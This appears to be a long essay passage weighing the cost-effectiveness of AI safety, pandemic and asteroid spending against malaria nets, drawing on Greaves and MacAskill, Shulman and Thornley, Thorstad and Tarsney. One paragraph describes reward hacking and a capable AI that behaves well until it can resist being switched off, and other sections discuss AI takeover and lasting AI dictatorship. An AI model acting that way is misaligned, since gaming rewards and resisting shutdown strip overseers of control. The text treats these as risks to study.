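The last column is easier to understand in years. At ten billion lives a century, AI work would be as cost-effective as the nets if humanity could expect to last another 250 years. The equivalent figure is 1.4 million years for pandemic preparedness and 900 million years for further asteroid detection.

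Spending on AI safety is about 5,500 times as cost-effective as spending on pandemic preparedness, whichever estimate we use. The higher risk from AI, 0.1% against one in 22,000, accounts for only a factor of 22. The other factor of 250 comes from cost, because Greaves and MacAskill assume that preventing 1% of AI catastrophes costs $1 billion and preventing 1% of extinction-level pandemics costs $250 billion. The pandemic programme is a broad improvement to healthcare whose cost is deliberately estimated on the high side, while the AI programme is a hypothetical package of well-chosen projects. If a similarly well-chosen pandemic programme could prevent 1% of such pandemics for $1 billion, it would save about 4.5 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, 180 times as many as the nets.

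### How wrong the AI figure could be

Greaves and MacAskill say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They have surveys to support the 0.1%, but the 1% is their own judgement. Asteroid detection is different because astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many remain, whereas nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a billion dollars has prevented.

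The comparison holds even if the estimated risk reduction is much too high. Spending $1 billion on nets saves 250,000 lives. To save as many on the restricted estimate, the same money has to reduce the risk by 250,000 / 10¹⁴, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The two assumptions imply a reduction of 10⁻⁵, which is 4,000 times larger. If the risk is 0.1%, $1 billion would only have to prevent one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

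A sceptic might therefore do better to question whether safety work reduces risk overall. Suppose $1 billion of it prevents 1% of catastrophes but causes 0.9% more by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. The net benefit is then a tenth as large, and $100 still saves ten lives. But if it causes 1.1% more, the money does more expected harm than good, and the larger the future, the greater the harm. It would be surprising if research meant to make AI safer did more harm than good across the whole field, but less surprising for a particular project.

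### A populous future under AI

Greaves and MacAskill count an AI catastrophe as equivalent to extinction in their AI figure, but they also expect a world under AI control to have a very large population. Whether a superintelligent AI wants to build temples, do research or make paperclips, more resources will help, so it has a reason to settle other star systems, and it would need a large workforce. The workers might nearly all be AIs, but AIs could have moral status, and a dictator who handed power to an AI might also want a great many human followers.

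On the total view, a future full of people is as bad as extinction only if their lives are, on average, worth nothing or less. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% is consistent with this, because they define it as the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. But the experts whose estimates they cite were considering existential catastrophe more broadly, so some of the gap between those estimates and 0.1% has to allow for AI takeovers that are followed by good lives.

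If the future after a takeover would be worth 40% as much as the one it replaced, preventing the takeover would save 60% of the value, and $100 would save the equivalent of 60 lives rather than 100. AI work would be only as cost-effective as the nets if the machine-run future were worth 99.975% as much as ours. Moderate optimism about machine civilisations therefore hardly affects the comparison, but on the total view, someone who expects them to be better than ours should not want to prevent a takeover. A takeover could also be worse than extinction, because an AI that filled the galaxy with miserable workers could do far more harm than the loss of 10¹⁴ good lives.

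The restricted estimate assumes no digital people and no space settlement, so it fits a takeover that kills everyone, because nobody would be left whose life counted. It fits a permanent dictatorship less well. If ten billion people a century went on living under the regime, the loss would depend on how bad their lives were, and a count of "lives saved" would describe it only roughly.

### Expert estimates of the risk

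Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligence between 1% and 10%. The median estimate was 5% at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and also 5% in a survey of 352 leading AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2018. People who think existential risk is high are more likely to attend a conference about it, but this bias is much less of a problem for a survey of AI researchers.

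*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Some individuals give higher estimates of the risk. Toby Ord puts it at 10% over the next century, by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith puts it above 10% before 2070.

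Shulman and Thornley explain why the danger might be real by describing how developers train AI systems. A developer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. It is very hard to write a function that rewards exactly what the developer wants. One system learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but it kept running to the right when researchers moved the coin. Such mistakes have been harmless because people could switch the systems off. A much more capable system might work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal, and behave well until it was powerful enough to resist. Companies and countries racing to build AI also have a reason to take fewer safety precautions, and those who most underestimate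 the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

The surveys are weak evidence for any precise number. Machine learning researchers know how to build AI systems, but this doesn't make them good at forecasting the effects on civilisation. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that respondents to the earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded questions. The repeated median of 5% may partly reflect people choosing a small round number. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2021 they predicted how well AI would do on four benchmarks the following June, and two of the results fell outside their 90% range.

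Even so, 0.1% is only a fiftieth of the median estimate in all three surveys. Anyone who thinks the risk is much lower than 0.1% has to be very confident that most of these researchers are badly mistaken. The surveys provide no evidence about how much of the risk $1 billion could remove.

### How much depends on neglect

Greaves and MacAskill call AI safety "extremely neglected" because Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focusing on it and was spending less than $30 million a year. Shulman and Thornley welcome the $20 million in grants for AI safety from the US National Science Foundation in 2023, but they suggest that the US government might spend up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade. The upper limit would average $1 billion a year, more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy was spending.

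Suppose that the value of the next dollar falls in inverse proportion to total spending, and that $100 saved 100 lives on the restricted estimate when the total was $30 million a year. At $3 billion a year, $100 would save one life, still forty times as many as $100 spent on the nets. AI work would save only as many lives per dollar as the nets once spending on it reached $120 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world GDP.

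At 10% of world GDP, roughly $10 trillion, it would do far worse than the nets on the restricted estimate, but on the main estimate it would still save about three million lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill leave open whether strong longtermism would still hold at this level of spending. The answer depends on which estimate we accept.

Returns may fall faster than this, as they did once Spaceguard had found nearly all the large asteroids. They might also rise for a while if safety researchers need a minimum amount of equipment or access before they can make progress. But the case for AI on the restricted estimate doesn't depend on the field being as small as it was in 2020, and a hundredfold increase in spending would not by itself defeat it.

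### What the nets do later

All these comparisons count future lives for AI but only present lives for bed nets. Including the nets' long-run effects could change the ranking, depending on how population size changes when more people survive.

Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) considers three standard models of fertility. In the first, custom determines how many children people have. The descendants of someone who is saved then make every later generation larger, so saving one person out of eight billion permanently raises the population by one part in eight billion. If 10¹⁴ lives are to come, saving one person adds 12,500 lives, and $100 spent on nets would add about 310, three times the AI figure.

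In the second, Malthusian model, natural resources set a ceiling on population. When many people die, the survivors have more land each and raise larger families until the population returns to the ceiling, so saving a life has no lasting effect on population size. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates fit this model best, since Newberry built the scenarios from the number of people a planet or galaxy can support. But Alexandrie and Eden point out that in this model, permanently increasing resources would permanently increase the population, so preventing extinction is not the only way to add a great many lives.

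In the third model, parents weigh having children against consumption and forgone wages. Wages depend on capital per worker, so saving a life and adding a proportionate amount of capital leaves wages unchanged, and the population stays larger permanently. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost at about $45,000, with $5,000 for nets and $40,000 for the capital. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, $100 would then add 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, more than a thousand times the pandemic figure and about a quarter of the AI figure. The ratio to the AI figure is the same on all three estimates of the future population, because both benefits grow in proportion to it. If the risk of AI catastrophe were 5% instead of 0.1%, the AI figure would be about 180 times the figure for nets and capital.

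They use the package to show that preventing extinction isn't uniquely valuable, even if we accept the total view. They don't recommend it. It would work only if the model held indefinitely, and they concede it might be politically impractical.

The third model also changes Parfit's comparison of the two wars. Suppose that the war that kills 99% of people also destroys 99% of the capital. The survivors' wages would be the same as before, so they would have no economic reason to have larger families, and the population would stay 99% lower than it would have been without the war. That war would then cause 99% of the loss of extinction. Parfit's assumption that the survivors would recover holds in the Malthusian model but not in this one.

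### If only people now alive count

We can also count only people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, reducing its probability by 10⁻¹² saves 0.008 expected lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $100 spent on AI therefore does about a third as much good as $100 spent on nets. But if the risk is 5%, as in the surveys, the same $100 saves 0.4 expected lives, sixteen times as many as the nets. The two do equal good when the risk is about 0.3%.

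The table gives the share of AI catastrophes that $1 billion would have to prevent to be as cost-effective as the bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would prevent one in 100.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Counting 10¹⁴ future lives | Counting only the 8 billion now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 1% | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 320 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,600 |
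| 10% | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 3,200 |

Someone who cares only about people now alive can still think that AI safety is the best use of money, but she needs to be more confident about what the money achieves. If people in the far future also count, the required effect is 12,500 times smaller. For asteroids and pandemics, preventing extinction is not enough to make the spending the best use of money if only existing people count. By preventing extinction, pandemic preparedness saves about 0.0000015 existing lives per $100, not counting the benefit of the many smaller outbreaks it also prevents.

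Comparing lives saved rather than years of life makes AI spending look slightly better, because nets mostly save young children, who might live another sixty years. Suppose that today's population is spread evenly between the ages of 0 and 80 and that everyone dies at 80. In a catastrophe today, each person would lose 40 years on average. In forty years, half of today's population would already be dead and the rest would have an average of 20 years left, so the average loss would be only 10 years. With a 5% risk, $100 spent on AI then saves 16 years of life if the catastrophe would come today and 4 if it would come in forty years, compared with 1.5 for nets. A person-affecting view therefore doesn't rule out spending on AI safety, but it makes the timing of the danger important.

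### A cost-benefit test for governments

Shulman and Thornley make the present-generation case to governments, using the methods that US agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. After allowing for the chance of surviving or of dying of something else first, they estimate that each American has about a 1% chance of being killed by such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

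They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, through vaccines, better laboratory safety and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion, and nuclear risk about the same. They expect these measures to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

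American agencies estimate the value of saving a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, for instance by accepting lower wages for a safer job. Shulman and Thornley use the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. For 330 million people, this is 181,500 lives.
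2. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

This exceeds the $400 billion cost, and about $517 billion of it goes to Americans already alive in 2025. Their own best guess is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, making the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using the Department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

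The weakest step is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and say the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they consider a low bar. That would remove about 5% of the decade's risk, while their best guess, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, would remove more than a quarter. Neither figure follows from evidence about particular projects.

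They also count all of Ord's 10% as risk of a catastrophe that kills billions, but he was estimating existential risk, which includes a permanent takeover that leaves most people alive. If half of the takeovers in his estimate would kill few people, the total risk over the century is about 12.5% rather than 17%. Leaving out engineered pandemics that kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects partly offsets this overestimate.

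Spending on AI risk is a small part of the budget, so it doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. On the cautious assumptions above, $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. If AI poses a 10% risk over the century, it poses about a 1% risk over the decade, and the money would have to prevent about one in 700 AI catastrophes.

A government might fund AI safety even when an impartial philanthropist would not. At Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves 80,000 people worldwide in expectation, at $12,500 each, so a philanthropist would do better to buy bed nets. But 3,300 of those people are Americans, so the cost is about $300,000 per American life, far below the $7 million that the US government is prepared to pay. Discounting at 7% a year would reverse the government's conclusion only if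 the catastrophe were more than about 46 years away.

Alexandrie and Eden's general method for comparing risks assumes that policymakers have already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of lives in the short run. This lets them rank risks by how long the losses last. The assumption is a problem if Shulman and Thornley are right that the US "is seriously underspending on preventing catastrophes". If governments have neglected AI, the next dollar spent on it also saves more lives now, and the ranking has to take that into account.

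Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments to fund only what cost-benefit analysis supports and whatever else citizens are willing to pay for out of concern for future generations. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify extreme measures for tiny reductions in risk, such as raising taxes, cutting Social Security and medical care, and building underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, which is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the achievable reduction. It would leave out projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, unless citizens chose to pay for them.

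MacAskill made a similar calculation in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion on the EA Forum. At about $10 million per life, he said, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. For 330 million people, the exact figure is $3.3 trillion. He was agreeing with a questioner who suggested that work on changing society's values would be more neglected than work on preventing extinction. If people come to spend more on preventing extinction to protect themselves, a longtermist's next dollar may do more good elsewhere.

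## Whether the risk ever falls: Thorstad's and Tarsney's models

The estimates for asteroids, pandemics and AI all multiply a small reduction in risk by a fixed number of future lives, such as 10¹⁴. This assumes that once humanity escapes the danger, it will live out that whole future. But the people most worried about existential risk often put it at around 20% a century. If the risk stays that high, humanity is more likely than not to be gone within four centuries, and surviving this century is worth far fewer than 10¹⁴ lives.

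In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad calculates how much smaller the expected future is if existential risk stays high. He accepts the total view and expected value reasoning because he wants to challenge longtermists on their own terms.

### A constant risk

The basic model comes from Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe, which the model treats as extinction. We get the value of this century with probability 1 − *r*, that of the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

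*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk stays at 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one, and if it stays at 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks alone. Starting from 20%, the risk falls to 18%, and the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 0.82*v*/0.2 = 4.1*v*. Starting from 2%, it falls to 1.8%, and the value rises from 49*v* to 49.1*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v* both times. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains exactly *fv*, whatever *r* is. The cut raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r*, so a higher *r* increases the first and reduces the second in the same proportion.

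Surprisingly, a greater danger weakens the case for reducing it when we compare cuts of the same absolute size. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20%, but 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk is not astronomically valuable on this model, but accepts that it could be "quite valuable" at present levels of spending. With ten billion lives a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives. Saving that many with malaria nets at $4,000 each would cost $4 trillion, so reducing existential risk could still be an excellent use of money.

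The model is a bigger problem for strong longtermism. The benefit ratio requires a far-future benefit many times larger than any we can achieve in the near future. Preventing extinction this century gains *v* during the century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* afterwards. At 20% risk, the later benefit is only four times the earlier one, so preventing extinction cannot achieve a ratio above four. At 1%, the ratio could be as high as 99.

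### If later centuries are worth more

Later centuries might be worth more than ours because they have more people or better lives. Thorstad considers cases where a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, its square, or its cube. Cubic growth would suit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of *v*.

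| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth can make the value astronomical, but only if the risk is low. At 20% risk, even cubic growth that starts immediately gives about 60 centuries' worth of value.

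This result would not hold if value grew exponentially. If each century were always worth 25% more than the last, the future would be infinitely valuable even at a 20% risk per century. Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% a year, average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and being a million times richer need not make someone a million times better off.

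He also considers actions that reduce the risk in every future century at once. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth throughout is worth about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*.

### The time of perils

The model gives much larger values if the risk falls after a while without our having to lower it in every century. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now because technology has given us new ways to destroy ourselves, but it will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and *s* in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

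*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than *fv*. The part after it is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe era. The next table again assumes that a 20% risk is cut by a tenth, and gives the results in units of *v*.

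| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Astronomical value requires a short dangerous period and a tiny risk afterwards. (For two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.1%, Thorstad's text gives 160 at one point, but his formula and table give 16.) Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

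But longtermists don't have to be confident in the hypothesis. Suppose we give a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century, and a 99% chance to a 20% risk every century forever. If the hypothesis is true, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000*v*, so the 1% chance contributes 160*v*. The other 99% contributes about 0.1*v*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a full billion years. If Beckstead is right, Thorstad needs reasons to think the hypothesis extremely unlikely, and a lack of good arguments for it isn't enough. Whether small probabilities should count in full is a separate dispute.

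What matters is the chance that later centuries will be much safer than this one. Uncertainty about a *constant* risk would not help in the same way, because a proportional cut is worth *fv* at every level of risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to other ways risk might change and to effects that last for different lengths of time.

### Why the risk might fall

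Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that we will mature as a civilisation and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much these virtues would reduce the risk. He points out that if a country with 5% of the world's people joined a united world, its government would act for at most twenty times as many people. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, because a government that cared twenty times as much might reduce the risk by much more or much less than that. But neither Sagan nor Ord explains how greater wisdom would make the risk fall so far.

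The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner described a more detailed mechanism in a 2020 model. Some workers and scientists produce consumer goods, which raise existential risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts them towards safety. Risk may rise for centuries, but it eventually falls exponentially towards zero.

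Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections. Most pessimists worry about new technology rather than consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For instance, equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Countries may also underinvest in safety, because each would rather leave the cost to others. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a 2022 forum post, makes the same case as Thorstad's article. One commenter there suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast enough. That is close to assuming that we will learn to control dangerous technology, which is what pessimists doubt.

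Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be out of reach of a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but we probably won't have them for millennia, and if existential risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting another twenty centuries.

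### AI as the danger and the way out

In a note, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says that whether this argument succeeds depends on questions about AI too difficult to settle in one article. In the abstract of his post, Thorstad (2022) claims only that the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak. So he has not ruled out the version of the time of perils hypothesis that matters most to people who worry about AI.

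That version requires superintelligence to arrive within a century or two and to pursue aims we would endorse. The superintelligence might then detect engineered viruses before they spread, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It might keep doing this for millions of years, for the same reasons that Greaves and MacAskill think an AI dictatorship could last. An end to existential risk would therefore not guarantee a good future.

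The argument therefore needs AI to be a large part of the danger now and also to end that danger. These claims support each other to some extent, because both assume extremely capable AI. But destroying is often easier than protecting. AI systems might help a small group make a pathogen without being able to defend eight billion people from it, or several superintelligences with different goals might threaten one another indefinitely. In either case AI would add to the risk without ending it, and reducing the danger from AI this century would be worth no more than *fv*.

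This argument has two further consequences. First, lowering the risk of an extinction-level pandemic before superintelligence arrives by one percentage point is as valuable as lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by one point, since both keep open the possibility of a safe era. Second, never building superintelligence would be an extremely large loss. Suppose the other risks come to 5% a century forever, so that a future without superintelligence is worth 19*v*, and a successful launch would lower the total to 0.01%, making the future worth about 10,000*v*. Launching would then be better than never launching unless the chance of catastrophe were above 99.8%. Waiting until the launch was safer would usually be better still, as Bostrom argued about settling space.

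### Correcting a published estimate

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, published in *Ethics*, Thorstad (2023) also argues that several well-known longtermist estimates are too high because they use cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period, ignore other dangers and overestimate the future population.

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives is correct if he means the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But the average risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive now can mainly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million is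 worth 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ / 0.2, or 50 lives, which is more than six orders of magnitude below Bostrom's figure.

The effect of other dangers is clearest in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for extinction-level pandemics, in which $250 billion cuts the risk by 1% of its value. They took 10¹⁶ years of human life to be at stake, from ten billion people living for a million years. One of their three methods gives a chance of such a pandemic of between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per century, so a year of life costs between $18 and $50. But if something else is likely to kill us within a few centuries, preventing a pandemic gains much less than 10¹⁶ years. With a total risk of *r* per century, of which *b* comes from pandemics, Thorstad calculates that cutting *b* by 1% in every century adds

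10¹² × 0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

years of life. If the $250 billion lowers the risk only in this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*.

Thorstad's other objection is that even if the planet can support ten billion people, its population need not stay that high. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries they have far fewer than the roughly two needed to replace the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Roughly, each generation would be 80% as large as the one before, so if four billion people are born in the current generation, the total is 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 and so on, or 20 billion.

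Thorstad does not apply this projection to the pandemic estimate, but the table's last row does so roughly. That row assumes that 30 billion people are still to be born, 12 billion in the next century and 8, 5, 3 and 2 billion in the four after that, and that each lives for a hundred years. Each row also includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| Correction | Cost per year of life if total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% |
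|---|---|---|
| None | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Include other existential risks | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Count a cut in this century's risk only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| Assume 30 billion future lives | $75,000–210,000 | $60,000–170,000 |

With a 20% risk, the corrections make the estimate worse by a total factor of 400, then 2,000, then about 4,000. The population correction adds little in this column because high risk has already removed most of the distant future from the estimate. In the 1% column, it raises the cost from a few thousand dollars per year of life to a level that few governments would fund. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life.

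AI safety does much better under the same corrections. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that $100 spent on it saves 100 lives. With a 20% total risk and 30 billion future lives, that falls to about 0.024, almost the same as the nets. But someone who puts the total risk at 20% will probably also put the risk from AI far above Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. If the AI risk is 10%, as Ord thinks, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 saves about 2.4 lives, a hundred times as many as the nets. AI safety would then be an excellent use of money, but not a case for strong longtermism, because half of those lives are in the first century.

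### Replies to the corrections

*Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that even a constant risk may be much lower than pessimists think. It cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year the risk is almost 10% a century, and at a tenth of that it is about 1%. On Thorstad's model, a tenfold lower risk makes an absolute cut of a given size ten times more valuable but doesn't change the value of a proportional cut. So how much the lower estimate raises the value of a safety project depends on whether the project would reduce a small risk by as many percentage points as a large one.

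*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another reply, makes the same point about cumulative risk with an extreme example. If the chance of extinction is only 0.001% every thousand years, the chance of surviving a billion years is still only about 0.0045%. But humanity could expect to last 100 million years, which would make the future enormously valuable. A low chance of reaching a billion years is therefore a poor guide to the value of survival. Thorstad's argument depends on the risk per century being high, not just on small risks adding up.

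The population projections depend on fertility staying low for millennia, and nobody has good evidence about whether it will. Some people expect groups with high fertility to become a larger share of the population, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children often don't share their parents' preferences about family size, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These points make a quick recovery less likely, but they are much weaker evidence about the next thousand centuries. A 1% chance that ten billion people live in each of the next 10,000 centuries would add a trillion expected lives to the 30 billion. If the risk were 20% in every century, that chance would add less than a billion, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive to most of those centuries.

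Thorstad also notes that digital minds might not follow human demographic trends. Designers could program them to value expansion, so they may be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. He observes that someone who wants a very large future population might therefore care more about the safety of digital minds than about human safety, and leaves readers to decide what to make of this.

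### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), Tarsney considers how quickly our influence over the future fades, even if the future is long. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health, where the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is reducing existential risk, for instance through pandemic research, to raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years.

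Raising that chance does good only until the world becomes the same as it would have been had we done nothing. Tarsney calls the events that bring this about exogenous nullifying events. A later war might wipe out the civilisation we saved. Or, if we had let humanity die out, another intelligent species might have evolved here or arrived from elsewhere. If these events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that our influence survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate.

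Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, so a constant *r* is compatible with a time of perils that ends before then. He thinks any such period would plausibly be mostly over by that date, but warns that new technologies could bring new dangers.

Tarsney estimates the effect of the $1 million very cautiously. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for the next thousand years, it could raise the chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. The money buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of labour in that effort, so he estimates that it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

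In his steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life every year. The $1 million is then worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / *r* years of life, which is more than 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012. In his cubic growth model, humanity also begins to settle the galaxy in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The value at stake then grows with the volume of space settled, so the threshold for *r* is much higher.

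Thorstad accepts the settlement of space but doubts it would be fast. Settlers who find plenty of land have little reason to leave, so he assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone sets off for the next star, about five light years away. This lowers the speed of settlement to 0.5% of the speed of light.

| Model | Highest rate of nullifying events per year at which existential risk work wins | Roughly per century | Average wait for such an event |
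|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state | 0.000000012 | 1 in 830,000 | 83 million years |
| Cubic growth | 0.000135 | 1.3% | 7,400 years |
| Cubic growth with Thorstad's slower settlement | 0.0000145 | 0.145% | 69,000 years |

The cubic model is very sensitive to the rate. At 0.001 a year, or about 10% a century, public health is about 3,000 times better than existential risk work, but at 0.00001 a year existential risk work is more than 30,000 times better. Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century would be far above the threshold if that level of risk continued, but Tarsney's rate applies only after a thousand years.

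The steady-state threshold looks too low for longtermism to meet, but it rises in direct proportion to the assumed effect of the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe this century by about 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's estimate. Other dangers could still destroy humanity before the thousand years are up, so the chance of surviving that long might rise by only a tenth as much. Longtermism would then win even if humanity stays on Earth, provided the rate is below 0.0006 a year, or about 6% a century. The dispute about AI is therefore partly about how much spending now can reduce the risk, which neither model is designed to settle.

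Tarsney thinks his models shouldn't be run on single best guesses, because we are very uncertain about all these numbers. He gives at least a one in 1,000 chance to the cubic model, and the same chance to a rate of one in a million per year or less if that model is right. The chance that both hold is only one in a million, but that is enough to make existential risk work at least 47 times as good as public health. Uncertainty also lowers the effective rate over time, because the longer our influence has lasted, the more likely it is that the rate was low all along.

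Tarsney concludes that the unpredictability of the future is a serious challenge to longtermism, but "not fatal". If we maximise expected value, the case for reducing existential risk still holds. But on some plausible views, it depends on combinations of assumptions so improbable that the chance of making the difference we hope for is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney is uneasy about this. He also thinks we may have reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With a rate of one nullifying event per 100,000 years, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years.

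Tarsney expects efforts to improve values or institutions to do less good than preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such improvements or make them without our help. If an AI regime could lock in its values as firmly as Greaves and MacAskill suggest, neither reason would apply to the values it started with. Tarsney's example does not cover that case, because he counts the future as saved whenever an intelligent civilisation exists, and a permanent AI dictatorship would be one.

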